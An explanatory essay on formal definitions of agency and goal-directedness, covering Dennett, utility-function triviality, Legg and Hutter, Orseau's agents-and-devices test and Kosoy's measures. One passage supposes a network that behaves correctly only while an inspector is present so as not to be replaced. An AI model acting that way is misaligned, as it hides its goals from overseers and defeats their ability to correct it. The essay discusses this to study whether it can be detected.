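# Mathematical definitions of agency, and whether they also define deception

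## What a mathematical definition of agency must settle

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. People, animals and chess programs are the usual examples. A mathematical definition of agency would make this description precise enough to prove things about, and to determine whether a given system is an agent and what its goal is. Such a definition is needed in practice because engineers do not write goals into a modern neural network. They adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it does well on its training tasks, and any goal it acquires during training is somewhere in those numbers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates why this matters with a drone that can deliver either a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even the pizza drone is dangerous if its map wrongly marks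 a highway as the customer's address.

Goal pursuit is the difficult part of defining agency. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) starts from the common view that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. It formally defines entity, action and perception for simple simulated universes, but leaves goal pursuit undefined.

### Two systems that hold a temperature

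Suppose two systems control the same kind of heater in the same kind of room. One is a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch below 20 degrees. The other is a small neural network that was rewarded during training whenever the room stayed near 20 degrees, and it now switches the heater on below 20 and off above. A month of logs from one system would be identical to a month of logs from the other. Few people would call the thermostat an agent, but some would say the network might be one. A definition of agency must settle what fact about the network, if any, could justify treating them differently.

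A system might be an agent because of how it responds to changed circumstances. Levine points out that a thermostat rewired to an air conditioner will chill the room it was built to warm. A system might instead be an agent because it chooses its actions by something that deserves to be called planning. Or there might be no fact that makes a system an agent, and "agent" might just be a convenient way of talking about some systems. Stating these options exactly requires a few terms.

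A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action, given everything it has observed and done so far. We write $\pi(a \mid h)$ for the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. The thermostat's policy depends only on the latest reading in $h$. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome or history, such as the minutes the room spends between 19 and 21 degrees. A prior assigns probabilities to possible environments before any observation, such as 0.9 to "the switch runs a heater" and 0.1 to "the switch runs an air conditioner".

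An ideal agent updates its prior by Bayes's rule and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, with no limit on computation. Suppose it turns the switch on and the room cools. The chance of this is 1 in 100 if the switch runs a heater and 99 in 100 if it runs an air conditioner. Bayes's rule multiplies these chances by the prior probabilities, 0.9 for the heater and 0.1 for the air conditioner, giving 0.009 and 0.099. Rescaling the two to sum to one gives the air conditioner a probability of about 0.92, so the agent starts using the switch the other way round.

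Where should the prior come from? Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, take it from description complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : M(p) = x\},$$

where $M$ is a fixed universal computer and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the computer $M$ changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. No algorithm computes $K$ exactly.

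The Solomonoff prior, as Legg and Hutter use it, gives an environment $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1024 of the weight. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, where nearly everyone expects 10 to come next. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but it takes longer to write down. The ideal agent that uses this prior and maximises total reward is called AIXI. Nobody can build it, because it is incomputable, as $K$ is.

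### Dennett's intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), an essay in the philosophy of mind, is a classic statement of the idea that "agent" names a useful way of describing a system. It compares strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out the thing's physical makeup and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it works as its designer intended. People predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, and the prediction fails if something stops the clock from working as designed. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

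Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour this last strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, and that nothing more needs to be found inside its head. He readily accepted simple cases. On his account, a thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He also recalls an electrician who explained to him how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning wants to find the best way to ground.

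That breadth is a problem for anyone who wants a definition to sort systems into kinds. The intentional stance predicts what the thermostat will do, but so does a description of its metal strip. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" to separate such cases from real wants. A hungry animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or physiological mechanism covers just those behaviours. Only the description "it wants food" groups them. In a thermostat, one mechanism covers everything. The network in the example does no better than the thermostat on this test as long as it only flips one switch. If it also learned to close a window, draw the curtains and call a repairman, the description "it wants the room at 20 degrees" would begin to group behaviours that no single mechanism covers.

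The unity condition is still informal, though, and isn't expressed as a number. A mathematician would naturally try using the utility function first instead.

### Why every policy maximises something

If we define an agent as a system whose policy maximises the expected value of some utility function, every system counts as an agent, because we can always choose a utility function that rewards exactly what the system does.

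The smallest case shows it. A system gets one reading, cold or warm, each with probability one half, and then chooses on or off. It has four deterministic policies. "Thermostat" chooses on when cold and off when warm; "reverse" does the opposite; the other two always choose on or always choose off. For each policy, define a utility function that pays 1 if the action is the one the policy would have taken after that reading, and 0 otherwise. The expected utilities are:

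| Policy | Utility built for thermostat | Utility built for reverse | Utility built for always on | Utility built for always off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Reverse | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always on | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Always off | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |

Each policy is the unique best policy for its own utility function. "Reverse", which heats warm rooms but not cold ones, maximises its utility function as well as the thermostat maximises its own.

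The same is true of longer runs. With ten readings in a row, there are 699,050 different histories after which the system has to choose, and hence $2^{699{,}050}$ deterministic policies. Each policy maximises a utility function that adds 1 for every step on which the system does what that policy prescribes. (If a run can end early, the function must stop adding 1s for good after the first departure from the policy; otherwise a system might gain by departing once to keep the run going.) Systems that act at random also maximise a utility function, because every system maximises the one that gives all histories the same value.

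The observation that any behavior maximizes some utility function is old, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, built a well-known argument on it. *AI Impacts' Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* retells the argument with a creature that only twitches. Some utility function rates that exact twitching above everything else. One remedy is to penalize complicated goals, and a definition by Vanessa Kosoy does this with the simplicity priors described in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems (2024)*.

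### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Readers who have met decision theory may feel that a famous theorem already settles this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, a lottery being a probability distribution over outcomes. It has four axioms, which Levine sets out. Under completeness, the system can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. If a system's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that

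$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_\omega L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \ \ge\ \sum_\omega M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $L \succeq M$ means that the system likes lottery $L$ at least as much as $M$. The function is unique up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. For instance, a system that is indifferent between a certain 18 degrees and a fair coin flip between 16 and 20 must have $u(18)$ exactly halfway between $u(16)$ and $u(20)$.

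This is a strong result because it reduces preferences over infinitely many lotteries to one number per outcome. But the theorem assumes preferences, without giving a test for whether a physical system has any or limiting what they can be about. The outcomes can be whole histories, including actions, in which case the theorem allows the utility functions in the table. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour an observer sees is consistent with coherence, since the system might rate that history above all others.

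The usual argument for transitivity has the same problem, because it relies on an assumption about the system's goal. A system that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it will have its original fruit and three fewer pennies. A system that likes going round in circles would make the same trades, and its preferences over histories would satisfy every axiom. The trades show incoherence only if we assume that the system cares about fruit and money and is indifferent to the route.

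A reasonable reply, given in the title of the first AI Impacts piece, is that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they do not entail it. Levine argues similarly that competition weeds out systems that others can exploit, and that reinforcement learning (training by numerical reward) scores a network's actions against an explicit objective. Networks that have been through enough of this may well end up pursuing outcomes. If they do, their training and environment explain why, and the theorem adds rather little. We also cannot infer the resulting goal from the training objective. Levine warns that a network trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its own aim, especially when its circumstances differ from those of training.

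### Fixing the goal in advance

One can escape triviality at a stroke by choosing the utility function before looking at the system. Legg and Hutter did this in their measure of universal intelligence. Every environment sends the system a reward signal along with its observations, and the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward that $\pi$ collects in environment $\mu$. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The measure does discriminate. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions paid off beats a system that acts at random, and it also beats Deep Blue, the chess computer, which is superb in one rather complicated environment and useless in the rest.

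*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that supplies the weights. A definition of agency faces a more basic difficulty. Suppose the temperature network is in an environment that rewards 20 degrees, but training has left it with the goal of 12. It forecasts the weather, works the heater skilfully, holds 12 degrees through a week of hard frost, and receives no reward. The measure rates it as unintelligent in that environment, though its only fault is that it has a different goal. Legg and Hutter call the random agent the least intelligent, at least among those "not actively trying to perform badly". That exception is awkward, because avoiding reward reliably takes just as much knowledge of the environment as obtaining it.

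They anticipate the worry that the goal is fixed. They write that it is fixed only "in a sense", since an environment can attach reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. This is fair for a system that acts in order to get the reward signal. It does not help with the case a safety researcher cares about, a trained network that may be pursuing a goal no one chose, because the measure needs the goal as an input and the researcher does not know it.

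### Behaviour or structure

All the proposals so far have been behavioural definitions, which depend only on what a system does, or would do, in response to inputs. Legg and Hutter rightly count it as a merit that their definition places no limits on a system's internal workings. A behavioural definition applies equally to a metal strip, a neural network and a person, and one can prove theorems about policies without knowing how anything computes them. But behavioural definitions are also permissive. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* points out that if being directed at a goal means doing as well by that goal as one possibly could, then every system is directed at every goal it cannot influence. A stone would count as directed at getting cheese, because nothing it could do would make it more successful.

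A structural definition depends on how a system computes its actions. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed one in which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The thermostat fails this test whatever its log shows, and the network may pass or fail.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues for the structural kind of definition. He says utility functions fit almost any behaviour, so they give us no particular expectations about a powerful AI. The intentional stance is more useful, but it works only when we already know roughly which goals a system is likely to have. We know this about other people and familiar artefacts, but not about a neural network with a trillion parameters. We needed a theory of agency to find out whether our intuitions about goals apply to such a network.

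His other argument is that a system can try to reach a goal without taking the best actions for it. Suppose the network reacts late every evening, so the room overshoots to 23 degrees. The goal that best fits its behaviour might then be "20 by day, 23 in the evening". To call the overshoot an error, we have to know what the network was aiming for when it acted, and Ngo concludes that this requires examining its cognition.

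He also objects to Hubinger's definition, because it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents "explicitly", and because the definition does not distinguish a planner from gradient descent, which trains networks step by step without planning ahead. He proposes instead a list of traits that come in degrees, including considering long plans, choosing between them by their outcomes, and adapting them when circumstances change. A calculator has none of these traits, while a navigation program that reroutes drivers around traffic has them to a small degree. The list is sensible, but he calls it a starting point, and it is not yet precise enough to prove a theorem from. Broadly, behavioural definitions support proofs but count too many things as agents, while structural definitions seem closer to what people mean by a goal but are much harder to make exact.

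The proposals and theorems that follow can be judged by how they answer three questions. The first is when a network counts as an agent. A definition might count only one of the thermostat and its learned twin. The second is what the agent's goal is. Even a complete record of behaviour doesn't settle this because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. For example, a network whose goal is 20 degrees and whose model treats its sensor as accurate acts exactly like one whose goal is 22 degrees and whose model treats the sensor as reading two degrees low.

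The remaining question is whether the answers would expose deception. Suppose a network has learned that inspectors replace networks that do not hold 20 degrees, so it holds 20 degrees whenever an inspector is in the building and pursues some other temperature when the building is empty. Its policy as a whole differs from an honest network's, but the inspector sees only the part that is the same.

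## Agency as the better explanation of behaviour

A goal and a mechanical rule predict a thermostat about equally well, but for most systems one works better than the other. Newton's laws describe a planet far better than any goal does, and "she wants to catch the train" describes a running commuter far better than an account of her muscles does. Two proposals make this comparison mathematically precise. They count a system as an agent when the goal is the simpler description.

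### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) imagine an observer who sees a system's inputs and outputs and tries to explain them. The observer can treat the system as a "device", which follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", which has a goal and does roughly what is best for that goal. The observer then checks which kind of explanation gave the higher probability to what the system did.

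Examples from Dennett introduce the idea. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule ("below 20, switch on") and the goal ("keep the room at 20 degrees") are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play at a high level just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. On this definition, a system can therefore be an agent without planning.

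The observer does not know in advance which rule or which goal is the right one, and so averages over all the candidates. Write $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the outputs. The two averages, called mixtures, are

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_{d} w_d\, d(y\mid x), \qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_{u} w_u\, \pi_u(y\mid x).$$

In the device mixture $M_d$, each rule $d$ has a prior weight $w_d$. In the agent mixture $M_g$, each utility function $u$ has a prior weight $w_u$, and $\pi_u(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a nearly optimal pursuer of $u$ would have produced those outputs. If the observer starts with a probability of one half for each mixture, Bayes's rule gives

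$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

In an invented example, the temperature network now controls a window as well as the heater, and the observer considers just one goal and one rule. The goal, "20 degrees", gives each action the network takes a probability of 0.9. The rule, "repeat the last action until the reading crosses 20", gives each action 0.7. Over 20 steps, the goal gives the whole record a probability of $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$ and the rule gives it $0.7^{20}\approx 0.0008$. The odds in favour of an agent are $(0.9/0.7)^{20}$, or about 152 to 1, which is a probability of 0.993. After 40 steps they are about 23,000 to 1. But if the observer thinks of a better rule that gives each action 0.85, the odds after 20 steps fall to about 3 to 1.

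If an observer sees only the heater switch, the goal and the rule predict the same actions equally well, so the probability of an agent never moves from one half. The metal strip and its learned twin also leave identical logs, so the test must classify them the same way. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) treats such cases as a reason to look beyond behaviour, since systems that behave alike can differ greatly inside, and outside constraints can prevent a system from doing things it otherwise could.

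Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability $1-\epsilon$ and some other action with probability $\epsilon$. They do not fix $\epsilon$ but average over all its values from 0 to 1. If the system took a best action on $T_+$ of $T$ steps, the average is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^{T_+}\,\epsilon^{\,T-T_+}\,d\epsilon=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T_+}},$$

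with a further division at each step when several actions would have counted equally. Twenty faultless steps out of twenty give 1/21. Eighteen out of twenty give 1/3,990, because there are 190 ways to place two mistakes among twenty steps. Mistakes therefore count against a goal without ruling it out.

### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried the test in a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves through the grid one cell at a time, in any of four directions. There are only four candidate goals, one for each balloon. A device responds to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons). This gives 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, so there are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. The device mixture also allows for rules that sometimes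 misfire.

The experimenters chose the triangle's path themselves and computed how well each mixture predicted it, without using any trained network. The loss they report is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the whole path. A lower loss is better, and each point of difference between two mixtures multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device loss | Agent loss | Approximate odds |
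|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 98,000 to 1 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, over 30 million to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
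| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

(For the circling and wall-following paths, the published losses do not match the published probabilities, so the table gives the lower odds.)

The circling path, a small square loop on open floor, uses only four of the 24 contexts and always makes the same move in a given context. If a context comes up $n$ times with the same move, the device mixture gives those moves a joint probability of $6/((n+1)(n+2)(n+3))$. Four contexts that come up six or seven times each give a total loss of about 18.1, very close to the reported figure. Guessing uniformly among the four moves would give a loss of 34.7 over 25 steps, so the balloon goals predicted the circling worse than guessing would have.

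The journey to the blue balloon took nearly twice as long as necessary, but it still counts as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach. A system that only reacts to the next cell would be unlikely to get there.

Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to describe the wall-follower as wanting to avoid walls, but argue that it no longer looks like an agent once its behaviour is explained by the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be right, but "avoid walls" was not one of the four goals, so the experiment never compared it with the rule.

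The path that changes balloons is the most revealing, because the observer's conclusion depends on whether the agent mixture allows goals to change. The mixture used for this path lets the goal change at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, and the observer is nearly certain that the path is an agent's. With fixed goals, the agent loss for the same path is 92.14, which would make it a device's path by about a trillion to one.

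The random path shows a smaller flaw in the test. Both mixtures did worse than uniform guessing, which would lose 138.6 over 100 steps, yet the probability of a device is 0.92. This happens because the two probabilities must sum to one, even when neither mixture explains the path. Anyone using the test should check the losses as well as the final probability.

### Which goals and rules to include

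Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative, and accept that the answer depends on what the observer knows and assumes. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which also builds on Dennett, points out that their test presupposes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. It treats the intentional stance as optional, since the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids sorting systems into two classes by measuring the extent to which a system can be seen as optimising a goal.

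The test can easily give the wrong result if the observer's list of possible goals omits the system's actual goal. The 2026 paper on information processing describes agents driven to explore and occupy as wide a range of actions and states as they can. They can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, but behave in far more varied ways. An observer whose list contained only ordinary rewards would attribute that variety to mistakes, and might well conclude that the system was a device.

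Orseau and colleagues consider letting the observer include every computable rule and every computable utility function, each with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. But each class then contains a version of the other. One of the computable rules is "work out the best action for goal $u$ and take it". If the planning is computable, this rule is only $c$ bits longer than the goal, where $c$ is the length of the planning program. Therefore $M_d \ge 2^{-c} M_g$. The odds in favour of an agent can then never exceed $2^c$, however long the record, whereas in the invented example they grew without limit.

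A similar bound holds in the other direction, because every deterministic rule has a utility function that rewards obeying it, and a few extra bits turn the rule into that function. With universal priors on both sides, the odds therefore stay within a range, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the length of the record. The width of that range depends on the lengths of the two translation programs, and hence on the observer's choice of universal computer.

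To fix this, Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which penalises rules for computing time as well as length. But the penalty applies to a device's computation and not to an agent's planning, so the test now favours agents and may make everything look like one. They propose handicapping the agents, for instance by giving goals the weight $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$. This is a reasonable patch, though nothing in the theory explains why the factor should be 2.

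### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy's definition charges for computation on both sides. She reaches it by way of two simpler definitions that fail.

The simplest definition calls a policy goal-directed if it is optimal for some prior and some utility function. As the thermostat table showed, a utility function can reward exactly what the policy does. Kosoy adds that the choice of prior can also make the policy optimal. For example, a thermostat's policy is optimal for an agent that wants the building to remain standing and is certain that any other pattern of switching would destroy it.

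Contrived goals and priors take many bits to describe, so an obvious repair is to limit their description complexity. Because description complexity is exact only up to a constant, the policy should have to be much more complex than the goal and prior together. That would make the goal a genuinely economical description. But if $U$ is the utility function and $\zeta$ the prior, then "the optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" is itself a description of the policy, and its length is

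$$K(U)+K(\zeta)+\text{a constant}.$$

A policy that is optimal for a simple goal and prior is therefore simple too, provided a program can find the optimum by search. Perfect chess, for example, has a short description, consisting of the rules of the game and an instruction to search every line of play. A program that followed this description would take far too long to finish.

Kosoy's answer is to make policies pay for computation. In her set-up, a program $P$ runs once and produces a circuit $R$. At every step, $R$ takes in the current memory state and the latest observation, and returns an action and a new memory state. Running $P$ is like training a network, and running $R$ is like using it afterwards. The cost has five parts:

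- description: the length of $P$
- computation time: the size of $R$
- computation space: the depth of $R$ or the number of bits of memory it carries from step to step, whichever is larger
- precomputation time: how long $P$ runs
- precomputation space: how much memory $P$ needs while running

The total $C$ is a weighted sum of the five quantities, with the two times replaced by their logarithms. Each bit of description has weight 1. Because of the logarithms, a brute-force search through all strings of $n$ bits adds about as much to $C$ as writing $n$ bits into the program. Kosoy uses the same measure for utility functions and environments. It also provides a default prior $\zeta_0$, in which an environment has a weight proportional to $2^{-C}$.

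A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a prior $\zeta$ and a utility function $U$ such that, for every policy $\pi'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(\pi')\ \ge\ D_{KL}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+C(U)+g.$$

In words, every policy that does at least as well must take at least $g$ more bits than the goal and prior together. The bits counted for the prior are the relative entropy $D_{KL}(\zeta_0\|\zeta)$, which is roughly the average number of bits lost by believing $\zeta$ when the world actually comes from $\zeta_0$. It is infinite if $\zeta$ gives zero probability to something that $\zeta_0$ allows, which rules out the thermostat that is certain of an explosion.

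The score $g$ cannot exceed $C(\pi)$, because the policy $\pi$ does as well as itself. If a thermostat's rule takes 30 bits to describe and almost no computation to run, its score is at most about 30, whether a metal strip or a neural network implements the rule. No policy scores much below zero, because a utility function that is the same for every history has a very short description and every policy maximises it.

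### A hard game and a list of coin flips

Suppose a trained network perfectly plays a board game that has simple rules and a simple goal but is very hard to play. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore memory use and add one bit for each doubling of computing time. The prior, which assigns nearly all its probability to the actual rules, takes 250 bits, and the utility function, "win", takes 50.

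The network's score depends on the least complex policy that plays equally well, where complexity counts both program length and computing time. One such policy is exhaustive search. Its program contains the rules, the object of the game and a 100-bit search routine, which makes 400 bits. If it has to examine $2^{600}$ lines of play, the computing time adds 600, for a total of 1,000. If no perfect player has a lower total, the network's goal-directed intelligence is at least $1{,}000-(250+50)=700$.

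If computing time were not counted, exhaustive search would come to 400 bits and the difference would be only 100, the length of the search routine. The difference would still be 100 if the game were a billion times harder, so it reflects skill only because computing time is counted.

Complex behaviour that does not help the network win does not raise its score, because a simpler policy that wins as often determines the score.

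Suppose a policy follows a fixed list of 5,000 actions, each chosen by a coin flip. The list has no shorter description, so describing the policy takes about 5,000 bits. A utility function that rewards only following the list must also contain the list, plus perhaps 20 bits for checking whether the system followed it, so describing it takes about 5,020 bits. The policy itself is one of those that do as well under this utility function, so 5,000 must be at least $5{,}020+g$, and the score $g$ is at most −20. The constant utility function gives a slightly higher score, about zero.

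### The wrapper objection

In the discussion of Kosoy's definition, one reader objected that it might still count everything as an agent. A reward function that rewards obeying a given deterministic policy needs only a few lines of code around the policy itself. Any such policy would therefore maximise some reward function that is only slightly more complex than the policy.

Kosoy replied that a small overhead is not good enough. With a wrapper, $C(U)$ is about equal to $C(\pi)$, so the score is near zero. A high score requires a utility function much simpler than the policy, so the "overhead" would have to be substantially negative. The reader then asked how the policy could ever be much more complex than the reward function. Any trick that compresses the reward function also compresses the policy, the reader argued, because one can recover the policy from the reward function with a small,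 fixed amount of extra description. Kosoy agreed that this is true of a wrapper. But the definition requires only that some utility function leave a large gap, as "win" does in the board game.

That settles the matter for utility functions. Kosoy also claims that one cannot cheat by encoding the policy in the prior, but the formula as written seems to allow it. Take the list of 5,000 coin flips again, with a utility function that equals 1 if a certain lamp is on at step 5,000 and 0 otherwise. This function takes few bits to describe. Let the prior give probability 3/4 to a world where the lamp is on at that step only if every action so far has matched the list, and leave the other 1/4 to the default prior $\zeta_0$. The relative entropy penalizes only probability taken away from $\zeta_0$, so it is at most $\log_2 4=2$ bits for this prior, even though the world given probability 3/4 contains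 the whole list.

Following the list earns at least 3/4 in expectation, while any policy that departs from it in the favoured world earns at most 1/4. Every policy that does as well must therefore reproduce all 5,000 coin flips, which gives the list a score close to 5,000. A meaningless sequence of actions thus scores as far more goal-directed than the perfect game-player.

### The unbounded version

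Kosoy at first thought that a definition of this kind needed a limit on computation, but later found that it also works without one. In the unbounded version, plain description complexity $K$ replaces the cost $C$, and $\zeta_0$ becomes the Solomonoff prior. This version doesn't fail the way the earlier repair did. "The optimal policy for $U$ and $\zeta$" is still a short phrase, but it no longer corresponds to a program that could find the policy, because the Solomonoff prior is incomputable even though every hypothesis in it is computable.

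If no computable policy does as well as $\pi$, the score is infinite, and Kosoy calls $\pi$ perfectly goal-directed. AIXI is the standard example.

In 2023 Kosoy published a revised version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an overview of her research programme:

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\left(\ \min_{\pi':\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]} K(\pi')\ -\ K(U,M)\right).$$

Here $M$ is a universal computer, $\zeta_M$ is the Solomonoff prior it defines, and $K(U,M)$ is the length of the shortest joint description of $U$ and $M$. For each goal $U$ and prior $\zeta_M$, the formula subtracts $K(U,M)$ from the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as $\pi$. The measure is the largest such difference. Kosoy calls it ADAM, for Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, and offers the formula as tentative.

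The new penalty on the prior resolves the problem in the lamp example. A prior that favours a world built around the 5,000 coin flips needs a computer $M$ with those flips built in. Describing $M$ therefore takes about 5,000 bits, which cancel the policy's 5,000 bits.

No computable policy can have a $g$ much higher than its description complexity, so Kosoy suggests reading $g$ as roughly "how many of the bits needed to describe" a policy contribute to its agency.

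Changing the universal computer used to measure description complexity also changes $g$ by at most a constant, and does not affect which policies score infinity. Kosoy contrasts this with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which has no such guarantee. For some universal computers, the default prior gives great weight to worlds where every action but one leads to an inescapable hell. AIXI then repeats the one safe action forever and still gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. However, Kosoy's constant may be large, and if it is hundreds of bits, a thermostat's 30 bits mean very little.

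A more serious objection is that a very good planner can have a very short program. A comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of a program that approximates AIXI by brute force. The program consists of a general planning routine, the utility function and a number that sets how much computing it does. That number can be huge and still have a short description. For instance, the Ackermann function's value at (1,000, 1,000) is far too large to write out, but describing it takes little more than the ten bits needed for 1,000. If the planning routine takes 200 bits, the comment's argument limits the score to about $2\times200+10=410$, even though the program would plan better than anything that could physically exist.

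The commenter presents this as a heuristic argument and leaves one step unproved. Kosoy accepts it as an important point. She expects the unbounded measure to be only a toy model, and thinks a realistic one would have to penalize computation, as her term $C$ does. Of the two, only the earlier definition properly penalizes computation, and only the 2023 formula properly penalizes the prior. A version that does both still has to be worked out.

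One variant of the measure replaces the length of the shortest equally good policy with a measure of how rare such policies are among randomly chosen programs. Kosoy does not know whether this variant always agrees with the original up to a constant. She conjectures that random choice is unlikely to produce a highly goal-directed policy. She has also conjectured that highly goal-directed agents have nearly unique goals, though her first formal statements of this were false. Her more recent posts include work on online learning and regret bounds for robust decision making, and the 2023 formula appears to be her latest version of the agency measure.

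### Scoring a trained network

The test from *Agents and Devices* requires an observer to know the best action for every candidate goal at every step. In the gridworld, this meant solving one small navigation problem for each balloon. The test could also work for a network that moves through a small simulated world, if the observer has a good list of its possible goals. No such list exists for a language model, and nobody can compute the best next word for a goal such as "gain the user's trust".

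An upper limit on Kosoy's measure is easy to find, because the score cannot exceed the length of the network's weights and code. LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta with about 7 billion weights, takes up about 112 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. A lower limit would be informative, unlike this upper limit, but it requires a proof that no policy with a shorter program does as well. Computer scientists can seldom prove that no short program solves a task, even for tasks much easier to define than the ones a language model performs.

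The 2023 measure is also incomputable, because both description complexity and the Solomonoff prior are. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, another reader proposed a short program that would test all small machines and copy the best performer, which would have kept scores low for every policy with limited memory. Kosoy replied that no program can measure the machines' performance exactly, because the measurement involves the Solomonoff prior. Incomputability rules out this shortcut, but it also prevents anyone from calculating a score. Her list of open problems includes how hard it would be to evaluate the earlier definition, which limits computation.

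*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* gives up some of this generality for something that a computer can estimate. It imagines two lotteries over policies. One draws a policy uniformly from all policies. The other draws a random reward function and then picks a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score of a policy $\pi_0$ is

$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid \text{random reward, then a near-optimal policy})}{P(\pi_0\mid \text{random policy})}.$$

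This is close to the odds in *Agents and Devices*, with random policies in place of devices. A problem with ten states and four actions in each has $4^{10}$, or about a million, deterministic policies. If the reward lottery produced a particular policy once in 10,000 draws, that policy's score would be about 105.

The experiments began with 10,000 small decision problems of this size. The researchers solved half of them to get optimal policies, gave random policies to the other half, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy. The most useful feature was whether a policy chose actions that kept the system in the same state. Policies with high scores did this less often and tended to move to states from which they could reach more states.

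They then trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies received a sparse signal, which scored one random token (a word or part of a word) in each sequence, and others received a dense signal, which scored every token. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from their internal activations. When tested on copies trained with a different set of mathematics problems, it correctly ranked one-token training as the sparsest, followed by ten-token training and then dense training.

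The classifier's generalisation to new data is encouraging, but it was detecting how sparse the training signal was. The researchers use sparse training as a stand-in for goal-directedness because a system that earns reward in only a few states has to look far ahead to reach them. The experiment does not test whether this link holds in language models. A model trained on one token per sequence need not have any goal beyond predicting text, and a model trained on every token might have such a goal.

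## Agency as adaptation to changed consequences

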